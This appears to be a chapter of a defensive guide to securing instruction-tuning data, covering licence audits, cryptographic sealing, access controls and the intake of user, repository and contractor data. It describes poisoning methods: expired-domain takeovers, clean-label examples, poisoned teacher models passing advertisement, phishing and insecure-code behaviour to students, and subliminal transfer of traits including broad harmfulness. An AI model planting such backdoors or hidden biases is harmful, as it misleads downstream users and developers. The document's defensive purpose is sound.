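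A bill of materials is like the parts list for a machine. Two formats from the software industry, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have extensions for AI, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026). For ordinary software, tools can compile the list automatically from the files in which a program declares the other programs it needs. AI developers declare their training data in optional tags, if at all. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face list their training datasets this way. Someone therefore has to compile much of an AI bill of materials by hand and remember to update it.

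These formats describe whole datasets or products. A datasheet might list 30,000 examples by 300 contractors without showing which ones contractor 112 wrote. It is best to keep a record for each example and have a script compile the other documents from those records at every release. The totals then stay correct without manual updates, which also helps where the law requires documentation.

### The Data Provenance Initiative's audit

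The best-known evidence on the state of public records comes from an audit by Mahari and colleagues, which covered 44 collections containing 1,858 datasets. Experts chose the collections because they were widely used. One, Dolly, had about 10 million downloads a month on Hugging Face.

The annotators traced each dataset back through its collection to its original sources. To establish the licence, they gathered every licence statement they could find on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code (a site that linked research papers to code and data), in the dataset's paper and in the collection itself. They then looked for a licence that the authors had given specifically to the data; a licence for the accompanying code did not count. They classified licences by whether the terms limited use to academic or non-commercial purposes, required users to credit the source, or required derived data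 to carry the same licence. Where a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest terms. Volunteers also went through about 500 papers to identify where the text had come from.

The annotators then compared their findings with the licences listed on three public sites:

| | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence listed | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Same category as the annotators found | 43% | 35% | 54% |
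| More permissive than the annotators found | 29% | 27% | 16% |

The rows overlap because the audit treated a blank as its own category. A blank counted as correct if the annotators also found no licence, and as too permissive if they found a restrictive one. After the tracing, 31% of the datasets still had no identifiable licence.

Excluding the blanks, the audit covered 569 datasets with a licence listed on Hugging Face. The listed category matched the annotators' finding for 260 of them, or 46%. For another 175, the annotators could find no licence for the data. The other 134 had a different kind of licence from the one listed, and in 124 of those cases the listed licence was more permissive than the one the authors had chosen. According to Mahari and colleagues, contributors to these sites often mistook the licence on a repository's code for a licence on its data.

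Missing labels also lead cautious companies to avoid data they could use. The annotators found 856 datasets whose licences allowed commercial use, but Hugging Face listed no licence for 677 of them.

The audit accepted the licences that authors reported. It did not establish whether they had the right to grant them, and it did not look for poisoning. It still matters for data integrity because people have a legal reason to preserve licence information but less reason to preserve contributors' names or edit histories, so those records are probably in worse condition than the licence records.

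### Audits from 2024 to 2026

Longpre and colleagues later extended their work to 108 text collections with 3,717 datasets, along with speech and video. They compared each dataset's licence with the terms of the websites and models that had supplied its contents. Measured in tokens, only 21% of the text had a non-commercial licence, but 99.8% had a restriction somewhere among its sources. Often the text was generated by models from OpenAI or another company whose terms forbid customers to use the output to build competing models. The 99.8% figure may exaggerate the practical problem, because counting tokens gives large datasets more weight and such terms may not bind people who never agreed to them. Still, anyone who read only the licences would have missed these restrictions.

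A group at Queen's University in Canada has followed licences further, from datasets to models and then to applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. The group's *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* examined datasets labelled with one of three common permissive licences. These licences require anyone who passes on the material to include the full licence text, yet 96.5% of the datasets lacked it. Among applications on GitHub, 74.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, so programmers evidently can keep such records when it is customary.

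*Don't Trust the Label*, the group's largest count of this kind, covers 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one link had no declared licence. Where every link had one, permissive terms stayed in place from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, but each kind of stricter licence did so in fewer than 7%. Some labels were false from the start, such as the one on Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library that circulated under a permissive licence the rights holders had never granted.

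One-tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model acquired a definite licence despite being trained on unlicensed data. Better records for a few popular datasets would therefore help many users. These studies include image datasets and cover only models whose developers disclosed their training data, so the percentages may not apply closely to instruction tuning.

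Tracing all this by hand is slow. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* that a dataset's legal risk can't be judged from its licence alone, and that tracing its full history at scale requires AI. Their employer, LG AI Research, built an agent to do this. Sohn (2025) reports that the agent takes 53.1 seconds and costs $0.29 per dataset, compared with over 2,400 seconds for a human reviewer. At those rates, reviewing 1,858 datasets would take people about 1,240 hours, while the agent would take about 27 hours and cost about $540. These are the developer's own figures, and because the agent relies on documents, it can't find history that was never recorded.

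### Sealing the files step by step

Cryptography can reveal any later change to the examples or their records. Dahme (2025) designed a scheme for this in *Poisoned Acoustics*, after an experiment on a program that recognises vehicles by sound. Relabelling 48 truck recordings (about 0.5% of the data) as cars made the program mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars. Its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%, so a developer monitoring only that figure would not have noticed the problem. The scheme needs only small changes to work for text.

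The team begins by hashing each example. The standard function, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text with the same one. For a text dataset, the hash of example i could be

hᵢ = H(idᵢ ‖ H(requestᵢ) ‖ H(answerᵢ) ‖ H(recordᵢ))

where H is SHA-256 and ‖ means joining end to end. Since the formula includes the provenance record, crediting the example to a different contractor changes hᵢ just as rewriting the answer does. The team has to settle the text encoding and the order of the fields beforehand, because harmless differences in these also change the hash.

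A Merkle tree then condenses the 100,000 hashes into one. The software joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until only one hash, the root, remains. With four examples, the calculation is

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

If someone alters example 3, h₃ changes, and so do h₃₄ and the root. Once the examples are hashed, building the tree for the whole dataset takes about 100,000 more calculations, which an ordinary computer can finish in seconds.

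An intruder who can rewrite the data might also recompute the root and replace the old one. To prevent this, a release manager signs the root with a private key, a secret number that should never be stored with the data. Only the holder of the private key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. Dahme recommends ML-DSA-65, a signature standard designed to withstand quantum computers. Without that protection, someone with a quantum computer might one day forge a signature and invent a history for an old dataset.

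The holder of the key could still sign a different root later and present it as the original. The team therefore publishes each root in an append-only log, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or remove old ones. Dahme suggests git, a public log like those for website certificates, or a blockchain. An ordinary git repository gives the weakest protection, because its administrator can rewrite the history unless other people keep copies. A company can publish the root without revealing the data, because nobody can reconstruct the examples from it.

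Before training starts, the training program recomputes the root from the files, checks it against the signature and the log, and stops if anything differs. The check must cover the same bytes the program will train on. If the program checks files on a shared server and reads them again an hour later, someone could swap them in between.

The signed package should include the mixing proportions, the repetition counts and the versions of the scripts along with the examples. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that changing a routing rule in the data-collection software can alter a dataset's composition even though its sources and the training code stay the same. Similarly, an engineer could make training use one contractor's work six times instead of once without changing any of the examples.

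In Dahme's design, each stage of the pipeline signs its output before the next stage uses it, which narrows down where an unauthorised change took place. Stages such as cleaning and file conversion allow a stronger check. They normally give the same output for the same input, so a second person can rerun them and compare hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that this doesn't work for training, because small variations in how the processors schedule and round their calculations lead to different weights each time.

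### Proving that one example belongs to the dataset

A Merkle tree also provides a short proof that a particular example belongs to the dataset. In the four-example tree, the developer proves that example 3 belongs by providing the example, h₄ and h₁₂. The checker hashes the example to get h₃, combines h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₄, and combines h₁₂ with h₃₄ to get the root. If the result matches the published root, the example was in the dataset when the developer signed it.

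Each extra level doubles the number of examples the tree can hold. Sixteen levels hold 2¹⁶ = 65,536 examples and 17 hold 2¹⁷ = 131,072, so the 100,000-example dataset needs 17. The proof contains one hash per level, so it has about 17 hashes, or 544 bytes at 32 bytes each. With a million examples, the proof would need 20 hashes.

An outside auditor could use such proofs to inspect 200 examples without receiving the other 99,800. The auditor should choose the 200 at random, because a developer choosing them could leave out anything embarrassing.

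Proving that an example is absent takes more preparation. Suppose the team wants to prove it has removed contractor 112's work. If it sorted the tree by contributor number, it could show that contractor 111's last example is directly next to contractor 113's first.

### Who may change the files

A seal reveals an unauthorised change but doesn't prevent it, and a mismatch on the day of training can delay an expensive run. Access controls make such changes less likely. Their basic principle is separation of duties, which means that no single person can make a change, approve it and release it. For the 100,000-example dataset, the division might look like this:

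| Role | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | Edit a working copy and propose changes | Alter a released version |
| Reviewer | Accept or reject other people's changes | Approve their own changes |
| Release manager | Sign a version after approval | Edit examples |
| Storage administrator | Manage backups and permissions | Hold the signing key |
| Training program | Read signed versions | Write to the dataset |

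Released versions should be read-only for everyone. Correcting version 1.4 then produces version 1.5 and leaves 1.4 unchanged. Dataset tools such as DVC and lakeFS save fixed snapshots, so a training run can refer to one while work on the next version continues.

The list of people with write access should also include the accounts that scripts run under. These accounts often have broad permissions, and nobody notices when they are active at night. Early in 2026, attackers got into the automated release system of LiteLLM, a widely used software package for AI applications, and published a version that stole passwords and keys. Cesarano and Monperrus use the case to show that a compromised release system can attach valid signatures to malicious files, because the signatures come from the legitimate system. A dataset's signing key should therefore require a person's approval each time it is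 used.

Two-person review is harder for data than for software because a single change may affect thousands of examples. Suppose an engineer proposes version 1.4, in which a script has straightened the apostrophes in 30,000 examples. The reviewer can't read them all, but can run the same script on version 1.3 and compare the hashes of the results with those in version 1.4. If 29,988 examples match, the script doesn't account for the other 12, so the reviewer reads those. When people make the edits by hand, the reviewer has to read at least a sample. Sorting these edits by editor and by contributor helps, since an attack may come from one account.

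These controls take time, and they fail if reviewers approve whatever arrives or if two people collude. A team of three can't assign every role to a different person, but it can still require that no one sign a release they prepared. Companies have long used such rules in accounting and software development, but no one seems to have tested how much they reduce the poisoning of instruction-tuning data.

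### What a signature can't prove

A signature proves that the data has not changed since someone signed it, but not that the data was sound then. If contractor 112's 100 poisoned examples pass review and enter version 1.3, the tree will include them, the release manager will sign the root, and every later check will succeed.

Dahme concludes that the only reliable defences are those that remove the need to trust unsigned files. That claim is too strong, because the attackers considered in the paper include a compromised annotation vendor, which can deliver wrong labels before anything is hashed. Cesarano and Monperrus identify a similar weakness in existing systems for certifying how software was built. Users of these systems no longer have to trust the file itself, but they have to trust whoever certifies it. An attacker who controls the certifying system can obtain a valid certificate for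 a poisoned training run.

Signing earlier shortens the period in which changes can go unnoticed. The contractors' writing software could hash and sign each example on submission, before any editor or engineer handles it. Contractor 112 could still submit poisoned examples, but investigators would know that they came from that account and that nobody had altered them afterwards.

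## Admitting data from public repositories, users and other models

Of the dataset's 100,000 examples, 70,000 came from public repositories, users and another model rather than from writers the team paid. The team also needs a procedure for deciding what to let in, because sealing the files doesn't ensure that their contents are sound. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, judge it impractical for any single organisation to vet outside data fully. They recommend combining several safeguards, starting with careful sourcing.

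### Six steps before merging

1. Quarantine the data. Download it to a separate storage area that the training program can't read, using a machine that holds no passwords or keys.
2. Identify the publisher. Start from the original authors' paper or website and follow their link, because a search on the hosting site may lead to somebody else's copy.
3. Pin an exact version. Note the revision number and hash, and keep a private copy of the files.
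4. Check the terms of the dataset and of the sources it drew on.
5. Review the contents. Run automated checks, read a random sample, and compare the results with the publisher's description.
6. Merge the data after a second person approves it, and carry the provenance records across. Anything with an unanswered question stays in quarantine.

For user conversations, the "publisher" is an account. For generated examples, it is the model together with whoever ran it.

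Quarantine protects the team's computers as well as its dataset. Cesarano and Monperrus recall that in February 2024 researchers found about a hundred models on Hugging Face containing malicious code, which ran on any machine that loaded them. Some datasets come with a loading script that could also run malicious code, so the team should read the script before running it, or take a plain-text copy of the data instead.

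The review is good at finding problems that affect much of a dataset, such as mismatched answers or contents that don't fit the description, but much worse at finding a small attack. Suppose 100 of the 40,000 public examples are poisoned. A reviewer who reads 300 at random, which takes five hours at a minute each, has a 1 − (1 − 100/40,000)³⁰⁰ = 53% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example, and may not recognise it.

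New versions of a dataset go through the same steps, but the steps take less work. If a publisher has changed 200 of the 40,000 examples since the pinned version, reviewers can read all 200. They should ask why each group of changes was necessary, since an attacker who takes over a trusted dataset would probably leave most of it alone.

### Stable links with changed contents

Some datasets are only lists of web addresses and labels, and each user downloads the content separately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is risky, because whoever controls an address can change the content it delivers while the list stays the same. Anyone can gain that control by buying a domain name that has expired.

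The researchers studied ten collections of web images. For $60, they could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. They bought a few domains from each collection, served no images from them, and counted the requests. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They searched for signs that someone had already poisoned the collections this way and found none. The one suspicious domain they investigated belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

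The proposed remedy is to publish a hash of each item along with its address, so that a downloader can discard anything that has changed. Six of the ten datasets now do this, and the most popular download tool can check the hashes. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes.

Hash checks also reject images with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Many websites resize or re-encode their pictures, so a strict check would have discarded 1.8 million available images. A hash that tolerates small changes would keep them, but Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker could design an image to pass it.

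Most instruction-tuning datasets are small enough to distribute as ordinary files, so a team can avoid this trade-off by keeping a private copy. But if the dataset lists links to forum posts, or a script fetches the newest version of a repository before every training run, the model may train on text that nobody has reviewed, even though the address hasn't changed.

Website owners may also serve bad data on purpose, as the Poison Fountain campaign asks them to. Landymore reports a source's claim that the campaign's members work for major American AI companies, and notes that it was unclear how many websites would join or how easily developers could filter the material out. The campaign targets web scraping, not instruction data, so it matters for intake mainly when a team converts scraped pages into instruction examples, and those pages should go through quarantine too.

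### Taking over a publisher's name

A dataset's reputation usually depends on the account name it is published under, and someone else can gain control of that name. An attacker may steal the publisher's password, or an access key that someone left in public code. Carlini and colleagues mention attackers who bought expired domains to take over the email addresses attached to them. The new owner of an address may be able to reset the passwords of accounts registered with it. If a publisher deletes or renames an account, a stranger may register the old name, and links in papers and scripts will then lead to the stranger's files.

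Hosts have partly solved this problem. The main ones keep a history of every repository and let users request an exact revision. GitHub also permanently retires the names of some heavily used repositories when their owners rename or delete their accounts. Less popular projects don't get this protection, and other hosts may not have the same rule.

Pinning protects a team that has already downloaded a good version. If a new owner replaces the files, the hashes no longer match and the download stops. Pinning doesn't protect a team that first downloads the files after the takeover, or one that accepts an update because it trusts the name. Someone should therefore check that the project's own website still links to the account before the first download and before each update. If an update appears after years of inactivity, someone should also write to the original authors, using an address from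 their paper or employer rather than the repository page.

### What volunteer reviewers can catch

Volunteer-written collections usually have some review of their own, which a team should take into account during intake. Super-NaturalInstructions took submissions through GitHub, where an automatic test checked each task's format and other contributors then reviewed its instructions for clarity. That process catches broken files and confusing instructions, but it could not cover all the examples. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection as 6 million examples in 1,616 tasks, drawn from more than 70 existing datasets. With an average of about 3,700 examples per task, a reviewer can judge the instructions and glance at a few answers, but a poisoned example from one of the older datasets would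 probably get through.

OpenAssistant had volunteers review individual messages. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes five kinds of task: writing an opening request, labelling requests, adding a reply as either the user or the assistant, labelling replies, and ranking the assistant's replies. More than 13,000 volunteers completed over 625,000 of these tasks, producing more than 10,000 finished conversation trees, in which one opening request branches into several possible dialogues. Labelling and ranking gave volunteers many chances to catch rude, irrelevant or obviously wrong text, and the organisers also moderated content and filtered spam. The average volunteer completed only 48 tasks, some of which involved labelling rather than writing, so most had little individual influence. However, a few accounts may have been much more active than average, and those are the ones to examine.

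Reviewers are less reliable when they judge the quality of long conversations. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an attempt to have paid crowdworkers rate each other's conversations with a chatbot. Their ratings agreed poorly with the researchers' spot-checks, partly because choosing between two answers became harder as the conversations grew more sophisticated. Volunteers would face the same difficulty, which would help a poisoner who writes plausible answers.

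Small collections can use a much stricter process. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a set of research problems for testing AI agents, accepted only 56 of 182 submissions. The organisers first checked each submission's authenticity and origin, rejecting any that seemed purely AI-generated. They then aimed to have an expert from a closely related field examine every remaining task. They met each new reviewer one-to-one and audited that person's first review. Nobody could do this for 625,000 contributions, but a large collection could use similar checks for newcomers and its most active accounts.

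Mutual review fails if one person controls the accounts of both the author and the reviewers. Choosing reviewers at random makes this harder. If an attacker owns 1% of the reviewing accounts and two randomly chosen reviewers must approve each example, the chance that both belong to the attacker is about one in 10,000. Honest reviewers may still approve a clean-label poisoned example, so random assignment mainly stops attackers from approving their own examples when honest reviewers would reject them.

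### Conversations with users

Users influence training data even when they write little. Cesarano and Monperrus describe how developers feed records of deployed systems back into training, along with users' ratings and indirect signals such as editing an answer or abandoning a conversation. If developers select chats by rating, someone who controls many accounts can affect which answers the next model learns from.

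Before admitting user chats, the team should check that the users consented to their use for training. Someone asking a chatbot about a rash may not have noticed a default setting that allows this, unlike OpenAssistant's volunteers, who knew they were contributing to a public dataset. The provenance record should include the version of the terms that applied and the user's setting on the day of the conversation. If a user later opts out, the team can remove the chats from the next dataset, but that doesn't change models already trained on them. Users also can't consent for other people whose emails or medical details they paste into a chat, so the team has to remove that material separately.

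A limit per account works only if the team applies it before sampling. Suppose the 10,000 user examples are a random 1% of a pool of a million conversations. An attacker would have to place about 10,000 conversations in the pool to expect 100 of them in the dataset. If the team allows each account at most ten conversations in the pool, this takes 1,000 accounts. If it applies the same limit after sampling, about ten accounts with 1,000 conversations each would be enough. If the team favors long chats, high ratings or rare topics when sampling, an attacker would probably need fewer conversations, because chats with those features are more likely than average to be selected.

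These limits require the team to know which conversations came from the same account. Deleting account identifiers as soon as a chat arrives protects privacy, but makes the limits impossible to enforce and a later investigation much harder. A reasonable compromise is to replace each account name with a random number and keep the list matching names to numbers under separate control, with a fixed date for destroying it.

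Waiting before using new data gives the team time to discover abuse. The best figures come from Wikipedia, which publishes complete copies of its articles on a predictable schedule. Carlini and colleagues estimated that vandals who timed their edits well could have got bad text into 6.5% of the English articles in a copy, because editors' later corrections don't change that copy. Waiting five minutes would catch about half of the edits that editors eventually reversed, and waiting a day would catch 90%. Chats have no community of editors correcting them, so a delay does little unless someone uses the time to look for abuse. For example, a team might wait 30 days and then drop all conversations from accounts that the abuse department has since closed.

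The last step is to look for groups of accounts acting together. Warning signs include many accounts created within a few hours, shared payment details, and the same unusual wording in seemingly unrelated conversations. The team should quarantine everything such a group contributed, including conversations that look normal. A person should review the group before deleting its data, because innocent groups sometimes fit the pattern. For example, thirty pupils with the same homework may open accounts on the same afternoon and ask nearly identical questions. Still, losing a few hundred honest chats does little harm when the pool contains a million.

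### Why the teacher model belongs in the record

Training one model (the student) on examples written by another (the teacher) is called distillation. The student can inherit a problem from the teacher's training data even if nobody has tampered with the student's dataset.

Chaudhari and colleagues tested whether a poisoned teacher model passes its behaviour on to a student trained on its answers. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 teacher on 10,000 examples, including 25 poisoned to make it advertise a fictitious shop when summarising product reviews. They then trained a 2-billion-parameter student on the teacher's answers to 5,000 new examples, 500 for each of ten tasks. The teacher inserted the advertisement in 69.4% of its review summaries and the student in 76.9%. Neither did so in other tasks.

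The difference between those two rates is within the experiment's margin of error. The growth in the number of bad examples is more worrying. The attacker wrote only 25, but at a rate of 69.4%, about 350 of the 500 review summaries in the student's training set would contain the advertisement. That is roughly 14 times as many as the attacker wrote, and well above the planning figure of 100.

In a second version, the researchers spread 50 poisoned examples over many tasks. On tasks that neither model had trained on, the advertisement appeared in 5.6% of the teacher's answers and 33.4% of the student's. Here the increase is far too large to be chance. A developer who tests only the teacher could badly underestimate how often the student will produce the advertisement.

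The bias also passed between Gemma and Qwen models in both directions. It persisted when the researchers trained all of the models' weights, a method that had nearly eliminated the effect of ten poisoned examples in the PoisonForge experiments. Other versions of the attack produced phishing links and insecure code.

Reviewers have some chance of finding this kind of bias because it is visible in the text. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest writing rules for what answers to each task may not contain. A rule that summaries of product reviews must not recommend other products would have caught the advertisements, even if no one knew the shop's name.

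### Traits that the data doesn't mention

Reviewers cannot find some inherited traits by inspecting the training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported that a student model can acquire a teacher model's preference from data with no apparent connection to that preference. The journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), gives the full experiments.

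In the best-known experiment, the researchers used a system prompt (standing instructions) to tell GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They filtered out every answer that contained anything except numbers and simple punctuation, and trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Copies trained on numbers from a model without the owl prompt showed no comparable change.

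A more serious version used a GPT-4.1 teacher that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. The researchers had it solve school mathematics problems and discarded 56% of its solutions, keeping only those that were correct and that another model rated harmless. A student trained on the remaining solutions still gave harmful answers to about 8% of neutral questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, compared with under 1% for students of harmless teachers.

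Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and a small training step changes the teacher's weights by Δₜ. For a student that learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, the argument is short. To a close approximation, its first small step is

Δₛ ≈ ηJᵀJΔₜ

where η is a positive step size and J describes how the outputs change with each weight on the inputs that the student sees. It follows that

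Δₛ · Δₜ ≈ η‖JΔₜ‖² ≥ 0

so the student never moves away from the teacher and almost always moves slightly towards it. The subject of the inputs makes no difference to the sign. The calculation does require the same starting weights, and it covers only one small step, so it can't predict how strong the effect will be after a full training run.

The experiments agreed with the theorem on the main condition. Traits passed reliably only between models with the same base, or with bases that behaved very similarly. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other, apparently because they share the same starting weights, but most other pairs did not. Preferences for some animals failed to transfer in some models, for unknown reasons. The researchers caution that their tasks were much simpler than real uses of distillation and that they don't know which traits can pass this way.

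Later findings differ on how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depended on the size of the added weights that LoRA trains, and that it disappeared in their open models when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the system prompt. In one test, a student named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% of the time with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training.

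Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that preferences transferred from teacher to student even when they trained all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model. Transfer also occurred between models with different starting weights, but it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student began as the same model, the student's preference exceeded that of every comparison model in 97% of runs, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of pretraining data, this happened in 19% of runs, with a typical gain of 0.8 points. These models are tiny by current standards, but a developer who trains all the weights or chooses an unrelated teacher should still assume that this reduces the risk without removing it.

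*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in eight kinds of training task besides lists of numbers, with uneven results. In summarisation, for example, a preference for whales carried over almost completely, while one for giraffes did not carry over at all. Rewriting the data is an unreliable remedy, since *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that traits often survived paraphrasing.

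In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied a deliberate attack that used ordinary instruction data. A favourable attitude towards a chosen subject passed between different model families and survived 11 kinds of check on the data. By default, the biased teacher model generated every example in the dataset. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, the attack's success depended on the percentage of biased ones, unlike in the backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues. Limiting the share of a dataset that comes from any one teacher is therefore worthwhile.

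The record for each batch of generated examples should therefore identify the teacher's base model and tuning data, as well as its version and the prompt. The prompt entry must include any system prompt, because the teacher that favored owls was an unmodified model given a few extra sentences of instruction, and nobody could have identified that preference from its version number alone. The tuning data is needed because testing the teacher is not enough. Tang and colleagues found that two teachers with about the same measured preference could pass on very different amounts of it, depending on how their training documents expressed it.

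Companies seldom reveal this much about the models they sell. A team using a closed model as the teacher may have to mark its base model and tuning data as unknown. A team using an earlier version of its own model can fill in every field, but the teacher and student then probably share a base model, and hidden traits pass most easily between models that do. An unrelated teacher reduces that risk but could still pass on visible bias, as happened between Gemma and Qwen.

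### Comparing the three sources

If time is short, the team should start with the teacher model, because it generated 20,000 examples and reading them may not reveal a problem. The public repositories come next, especially any that supplied thousands of examples. An individual user can do the least damage, provided the limits on accounts work.

| Source | Cost of checking | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
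| Public repositories | Hours or days for the first version of each dataset, and less for updates because reviewers read only the changes | Poisoned examples that were already in the pinned version, or in an older dataset it drew on |
| Users | Continuous work on consent, account limits and coordinated groups | A patient attacker with many accounts that look ordinary |
| Other models | Low if the team trained the teacher and kept records; no amount of money buys a full check of a closed model | Inherited behaviour that affects the whole batch and may not be visible in the text |

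## Checking the work of crowdworkers, contractors and data vendors

The remaining 30,000 of the dataset's 100,000 examples come from the 300 contractors. The team, or the vendor it buys from, can ask these people for identification, train them, test them and stop giving them work, which it can't do with the owner of a public repository. Most of the usual controls are meant to catch people who are careless, unqualified or in a hurry. They work much less well against a patient poisoner, who may write 80 good examples to slip in 20 bad ones.

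### Identity checks

Before giving someone work, a vendor usually asks for a name, address, phone number, photo ID and tax details. These checks make it harder for one person to open many accounts or to return under a new name after being dismissed, and they give investigators someone to contact. They don't detect bad intentions, so someone who plans to poison the data and signs up with a genuine passport will pass.

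A check at sign-up also can't show who does the work later. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts that have passed the check. It most often mentions Outlier, a platform where freelancers for the data vendor Scale AI write and rate training data. Outlier pays according to local wages, so an account registered in Canada earns far more than one registered in India. Some owners rent out their accounts and split the earnings. A worker in Kenya told undercover reporters that the owner of a Canadian account gave him half, and another said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

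The size of this market is uncertain, partly because some sellers cheat their customers. The reporters paid one seller $100 for an account advertised at $70 and never received it. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it monitors accounts for fraud. It did not directly answer when the reporters asked whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. A team should therefore treat "contractor 112" in a provenance record as an account that several people may have used.

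### Training and questions with known answers

Training mainly prevents honest mistakes. New contractors typically read a guide, study good and bad answers, take a short test and get comments on their first few examples. If the guide doesn't specify whether a one-sentence summary should keep an apology, some contractors will keep it and others won't, and the model will learn both habits. The training also helps anyone trying to poison the data, because the guide shows what reviewers will accept.

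To find contractors who lack the skill or don't try, teams mix in questions whose answers they already know. For example, a contractor might have to decide whether a summary that gives the wrong day for the plumber's visit is acceptable. Suppose each contractor gets ten such questions and must answer at least nine correctly. Someone who is right 95% of the time has a 91% chance of passing, while someone who is right 60% of the time has about a 5% chance. Out of 300 contractors who are each right 95% of the time, about 26 would fail by bad luck. A second attempt with new questions would reduce that to about two, and would raise the weaker contractor's chance of passing to only 9%.

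These questions work better for judging tasks than for writing tasks, because most requests have many acceptable answers. A team can still use the questions to check writers by asking them to judge some examples as well, or by including requests with checkable answers, such as a calculation.

Check questions measure ability and effort, so a competent poisoner passes them as often as any other competent worker. If contractors write their own requests, answering check questions is a separate task from writing the poisoned examples, and the poisoner can do it perfectly. If the team supplies the requests, a check question could expose the poisoner only if it happened to involve the trigger. For example, someone who plants a habit about marzipan will answer a question about bicycle repair normally.

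### Duplicate assignment and agreement scores

When no one knows the right answer in advance, a team can give the same task to two or more people and see whether they agree. The raw percentage of agreement can be misleading. Suppose two reviewers each accept 90% of the examples they read, and give the same verdict on 85%. If both were deciding at random at those rates, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa, a common agreement score, corrects for this:

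κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The reviewers' score is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.17. A score of 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0 would be no better than chance. A low score may mean that one reviewer is clicking at random, that the instructions are unclear, or that the question is a matter of taste, so someone has to read the disputed examples.

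Having a second writer answer every request would double the cost of the written work. If the team sent 5% of its requests to a second writer, about five of a poisoner's 100 examples would have another answer to compare with. But the comparison would often be inconclusive, because two good answers to an open-ended request differ anyway, and a clean-label answer that mentions a certain brand may look like ordinary variation.

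A poisoner who works as a reviewer is even harder to find this way. If they review 500 examples, approve ten poisoned ones and judge the rest honestly, their agreement with colleagues changes by at most two percentage points, and differences of that size are common among honest reviewers.

### Timing data and second review

Most work platforms can record how long a contractor spends on each task. Typing a 300-word answer at 40 words a minute takes seven and a half minutes, so someone who submits one after 90 seconds probably pasted it. The text may have come from a chatbot, a website or the contractor's own draft in a word processor, so a fast submission is a reason to look more closely at that person's work. Timing checks are good at finding people who rush, but they can miss a poisoner, who has no particular need to rush.

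In a second review, another person reads the example and accepts, corrects or rejects it. At three minutes each, reviewing all 30,000 examples would take 1,500 hours. Second review is the best of the usual controls for finding factual errors, including dirty-label poisoned examples. Clean-label poisoned examples tend to pass because each one has an acceptable answer when read alone.

Reviewers are more likely to notice poisoned examples if they read each contractor's work together. Suppose a contractor has poisoned 20 of 100 examples. A reviewer who reads 20 at random will see four poisoned ones on average, and has a 99.3% chance of seeing at least one. Four product reviews recommending the same shop are fairly conspicuous in a batch of 20 from one person. In a random sample of the whole dataset, the same four would be scattered among other people's work, if they appeared at all. Reading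 20 examples from each of the 300 contractors takes 300 hours, a fifth of the time needed to read everything. The reviewer has to recognise a pattern without knowing beforehand what it is, so the method works better for a repeated brand name than for a slight political slant.

### Limits on each contributor

A team can also cap how many examples it accepts from each contributor, which limits the damage one person can do even if nobody detects it. With a cap of 100, one contractor could supply all 100 poisoned examples in the planning figure. With a cap of 20, an attacker would need five accounts, but the team would need 1,500 contractors to produce the same 30,000 examples.

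| Limit per contractor | Contractors needed for 30,000 examples | Accounts needed for 100 poisoned examples | Accounts needed for 10 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 600 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 1,500 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 6,000 | 20 | 2 |

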